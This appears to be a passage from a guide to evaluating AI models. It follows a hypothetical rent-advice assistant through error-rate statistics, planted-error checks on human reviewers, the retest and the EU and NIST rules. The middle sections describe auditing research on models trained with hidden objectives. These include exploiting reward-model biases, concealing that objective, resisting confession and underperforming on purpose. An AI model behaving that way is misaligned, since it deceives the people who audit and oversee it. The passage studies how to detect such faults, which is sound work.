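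The specialists find 12 errors in the 300 answers, a rate of 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%, using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when errors are rare. Nine of the errors are among the 60 answers that confidently state a year, a rate of 15%. The other three are among the remaining 240 answers, a rate of 1.25%, so the overall 4% is a poor estimate for either group.

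A sample of 300 is also rather small for a limit of 3%. Even if the specialists never missed an error, the upper end of the range would stay below 3% only if they found three errors or fewer. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would fail about 35% of the time. With 1,000 answers, an assistant could make up to 19 errors and still pass, and one with a true error rate of 1% would almost always pass.

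These calculations assume that errors occur independently. If the 300 answers cover only ten cities, one false belief about one city could account for most of the errors, and a different choice of cities might give a very different result. The company should sample many cities and calculate the range by city as well as by answer. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a more general approach, which is to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores with statistical models called generalised linear mixed models. NIST tested these on results from 22 language models and found that they often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

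The sample also contains only approved answers. Checking 100 rejected ones as well would show whether the contractors turn down correct answers that sound hesitant.

### Planting errors in the sample

The specialists can miss errors too. To find out how often, a staff member who won't check any answers takes 20 more answers that are known to be correct, puts a mistake in each and mixes them with the 300. The specialists know that the batch may contain planted errors, but not how many or where. Afterwards the company removes the 20 answers so that they don't count towards the error rate or end up in training data.

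The specialists find 14 of the 20, or 70%. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 12 they found are only 70% of the total, so

estimated error rate = 4% / 0.7 ≈ 5.7%.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers, the true error rate is probably between about 3% and 11%.

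The correction also depends on which errors the company plants. Here half of the planted errors were wrong years and half were other slips.

| Kind of answer | Real errors found | Planted errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident statement of a year | 9 of 60 answers | 5 of 10 | 18 (30%) |
| Everything else | 3 of 240 answers | 9 of 10 | 3.3 (1.4%) |
| Total | 12 of 300 answers | 14 of 20 | 21.3 (7.1%) |

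Correcting for each kind of error separately gives an estimate of 7.1% instead of 5.7%. The single correction was too small because wrong years were harder to find and made up three-quarters of the real errors found but only half of the planted ones. With ten planted errors of each kind, the new estimate is also rough, but the company can use it to decide where to look.

The five answers with wrong years that the specialists missed all give the year a council voted for a rent cap instead of the year the cap took effect. A popular tenants' guide makes the same mistake. The contractors had relied on it, and so had the specialists when they were short of time. The specialists' review had seemed to be an outside reference, but it shared the contractors' error. The company found this out only because it had planted errors whose correct answers came from the ordinances themselves.

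The company should also count false alarms, since a specialist who marks everything as wrong would find all 20. Here, a second specialist checked each of the 12 errors against the ordinance and confirmed them all.

### Planting a fault in the model

Planted answers test the people who check answers. A developer can test a whole evaluation by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. Researchers call this an auditing game.

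In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which teams looked for a planted fault closely related to bias laundering. They taught a language model that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to conceal that. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective, which is easier than listing all 52 biases. The remaining team's failure shows that competent people can examine a faulty model and not find the fault.

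Later researchers have used an open copy of this model to test automatic methods. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared it with the model it had been before the extra training. Language models give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. Kocher and colleagues ran both versions on the same ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the planted biases, and proceeded in three steps:

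1. At each position in the text, subtract the original model's score for each token from the altered model's score.
2. List the tokens whose scores rose most. By default the list has 100 tokens, and the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and show the auditor the most frequent ones.

Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI". Others included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of chemical elements, all of which feature in planted biases. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colours, which pointed to a planted belief about Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, it revealed a bias about how to write probabilities.

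The method doesn't need access to a model's internal activity, but it needs the token scores of both versions, which a customer using a finished chatbot usually can't get. The tokens also give an auditor only a clue. "Chocolate" suggests that something about chocolate changed, but the auditor still has to discover that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without that list might overlook "math" or "Tech", two of the tokens they counted as matches.

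This comparison would be less useful for the rent assistant, because a habit of confidently stating the wrong year has no distinctive word like "chocolate". Also, if the assistant learned the false years from the tenants' guide before any contractor rated an answer, both versions might have the fault, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

### How success depends on the fault and the tools

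One game with one model can't show how good an auditing method is in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included deferring to users who are wrong, flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Each model then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing.

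The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a faulty model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, since a real evaluator would have to follow up all ten guesses.

| Auditor's access | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
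| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made results worse because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only wrote prompts.

How a model was trained affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3% of its attempts on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluation team that practised only on the document-trained models would therefore be overconfident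 about auditing the others.

When the auditor chatted with the model, it identified sycophancy, meaning deference to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64 attempts. It succeeded in 41 when it could read summaries of conversations that another program, Petri, had held with the model. But for a different behaviour, strong concern for animal welfare, the summaries lowered its successes from 60 of 64 to 37. The auditor also mistook another behaviour for sycophancy when one model grew more and more peppy as a conversation went on, even though the summaries described this directly.

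*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic agent that did better on a smaller set. It held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A figure like 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers planted the faults.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find than real ones

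Deliberate training on a narrow subject tends to leave traces. A model that has studied many documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in models' internal activity and argue that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to catch. Mixing unrelated text into the training makes the traces fainter. A bias that a model picks up from thousands of ratings on every subject, along with everything else those ratings teach, is probably even more diffuse.

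Someone also has to think of an error to plant it. If everyone at the company believes the tenants' guide, nobody will plant its mistakes, and the specialists could find all 20 planted errors while missing the real ones that come from the guide.

The real errors in the sample are ones the contractors approved, so they are likely to be unusually convincing. Planted errors in answers haven't been through that review. The company can narrow this gap by first showing the contractors a larger set of planted errors and using only those they approve. It can also reuse real mistakes discovered through tenants' complaints.

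Finally, auditors in a game know that there is something to find, and they stop when they find it. In ordinary work, most models will seem fine, and people under a deadline may stop looking sooner. Including some models with no planted fault helps correct for this and also exposes guessing. In another 2025 game, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. Two were, but the team classified only one of the five correctly, according to Kocher and colleagues.

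Planted faults are not always easier to detect than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal their planted faults, whereas a model that has absorbed a rater's mistake has had no such training and may repeat the mistake to anyone who asks. But for errors that people have already overlooked once, it seems safest to treat the detection rate for planted errors as an upper limit on the rate for real ones. If the specialists find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the 12 errors found in the sample imply a true error rate of about 11%.

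### The decision, the correction and the retest

The company defined its cautious estimate in advance as the upper end of the 95% range divided by the share of planted errors the specialists found. This gives 6.9% / 0.7, or about 10%, for all approved answers and about 52% for confident statements of a year. Both are far above the limits, and the specialists missed too many planted errors, so the manager blocks the release.

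The company then has to correct the check and the assistant separately. It fixes the check by requiring the specialists to quote the ordinance for every year they accept. To fix the assistant, data staff find every training comparison in which an answer states a year, relabel it using the ordinances and train the assistant again. The company keeps both the old and the new labels on file.

The retest uses new questions about different cities. If the company had added the 12 corrected answers to the training data, the assistant could answer all 300 original questions correctly, and the calculation would put its error rate below 1%, even if it still gave the wrong year for every other city. The people who write the new questions know that the assistant answers questions about rent, but they didn't design the correction and don't know that it concerned years. Another staff member plants the errors.

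This time the specialists check 1,000 approved answers, 200 of which confidently state a year.

| | First test | Retest | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, all answers | 12 of 300 (4%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | |
| 95% range | 2.3% to 6.9% | 0.4% to 1.6% | |
| Cautious estimate, all answers | 10% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Errors found, stated years | 9 of 60 (15%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | |
| Cautious estimate, stated years | 52% | 4.5% | 6% |
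| Planted errors found | 14 of 20 (70%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | At least 90% |

The assistant passes all three limits. The company should still check that it hasn't overcorrected, as some reward-model developers did when they tried to remove a preference for long answers. The assistant might have become accurate about years by declining to give them. The company can measure this in the retest by counting how often the assistant hedges or leaves out a year that the ordinances make clear.

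If the assistant had failed again, the company could have repeated the process. But a bad model that has a 5% chance of passing any single test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so the plan should limit the number of retests, and the company should report all of them. The company could also have released the assistant for other questions and sent questions about dates to a person.

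### What the report should say about the evaluators

Reports on models usually describe the model and the test questions. To judge whether an evaluation could have missed a shared error, a reader needs to know about the evaluators too:

- how many people judged the answers, and their profession, country and employer;
- whether any of them had also supplied training ratings or worked with the model;
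- what instructions and sources they used, how long they had for each answer, and whether they saw a model's suggestion first;
- which model judges the company used, in which versions, and how far their errors overlapped;
- who wrote the reference answers, and how often someone successfully disputed one;
- which errors the company planted, and which of them the evaluators missed;
- every test, including those that the model failed, and who made the decision.

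For the rent assistant, a short version might read:

> Housing specialists checked 1,000 answers against city ordinances and found eight errors. They also found 38 of the 40 errors we had planted. The contractors who approved these answers had also supplied the training ratings. A previous version of the model failed the same test, mainly because it gave wrong years for rent caps. We did not test answers about commercial leases.

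The last sentence matters because a reader might otherwise assume that the result covers every question a tenant could ask.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates several parts of this process for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The rent assistant probably isn't in that class.

The rule on data is the most relevant here. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must do so "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a company that trains its next model on labels its last model suggested. The article also covers how people labelled the data and what the provider assumes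 the data measure. A provider that treated contractors' approval as proof of a correct answer would have to examine that assumption.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to override it and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong advice, though the experiment with human resources and banking professionals suggested that awareness may not be enough.

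According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

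Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026:

- Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026 they extend to systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.
- Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The Code of Practice for these models calls for evaluations that are valid and reproducible.
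- Providers of systems that generate text, images or other content must mark the output as artificial. For systems that were on the market before August 2026, this duty starts on 2 December 2026.

None of these specifically requires looking for errors that a model shares with its raters. But the Omnibus removed an obstacle for companies that want to look for discrimination. A new Article 4a lets them process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and companies must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The article explicitly creates no obligation to carry out such checks for companies whose systems aren't high-risk.

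Ordinary discrimination law applies regardless of these dates. The Commission for Racial Equality found against St George's in 1988 without any law about AI.

### What NIST and its partners recommend

The American guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft of guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to fit an objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In August, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for designing a set of tests around an organisation's own goals. Its scope is wider because it is meant to assess a system's real-world effects. The comment period ended on 6 October.

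The international network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and covers automatic grading in more detail. It warns that automating can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. Evaluators should check the grader for bias and validate its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

That last piece of advice is sound only if the right people supply the judgements. If the rent company validated a model judge against its contractors' judgements, it would favour a judge that accepted the false years. It needs to validate the judge against the specialists' corrected verdicts and test it with planted errors, as it did the specialists.

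NIST has also started to run tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 it launched a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't correct an answer key written by people who made the same mistakes as those who trained the model. Secret tests therefore need the same checks on their reference answers as public ones.
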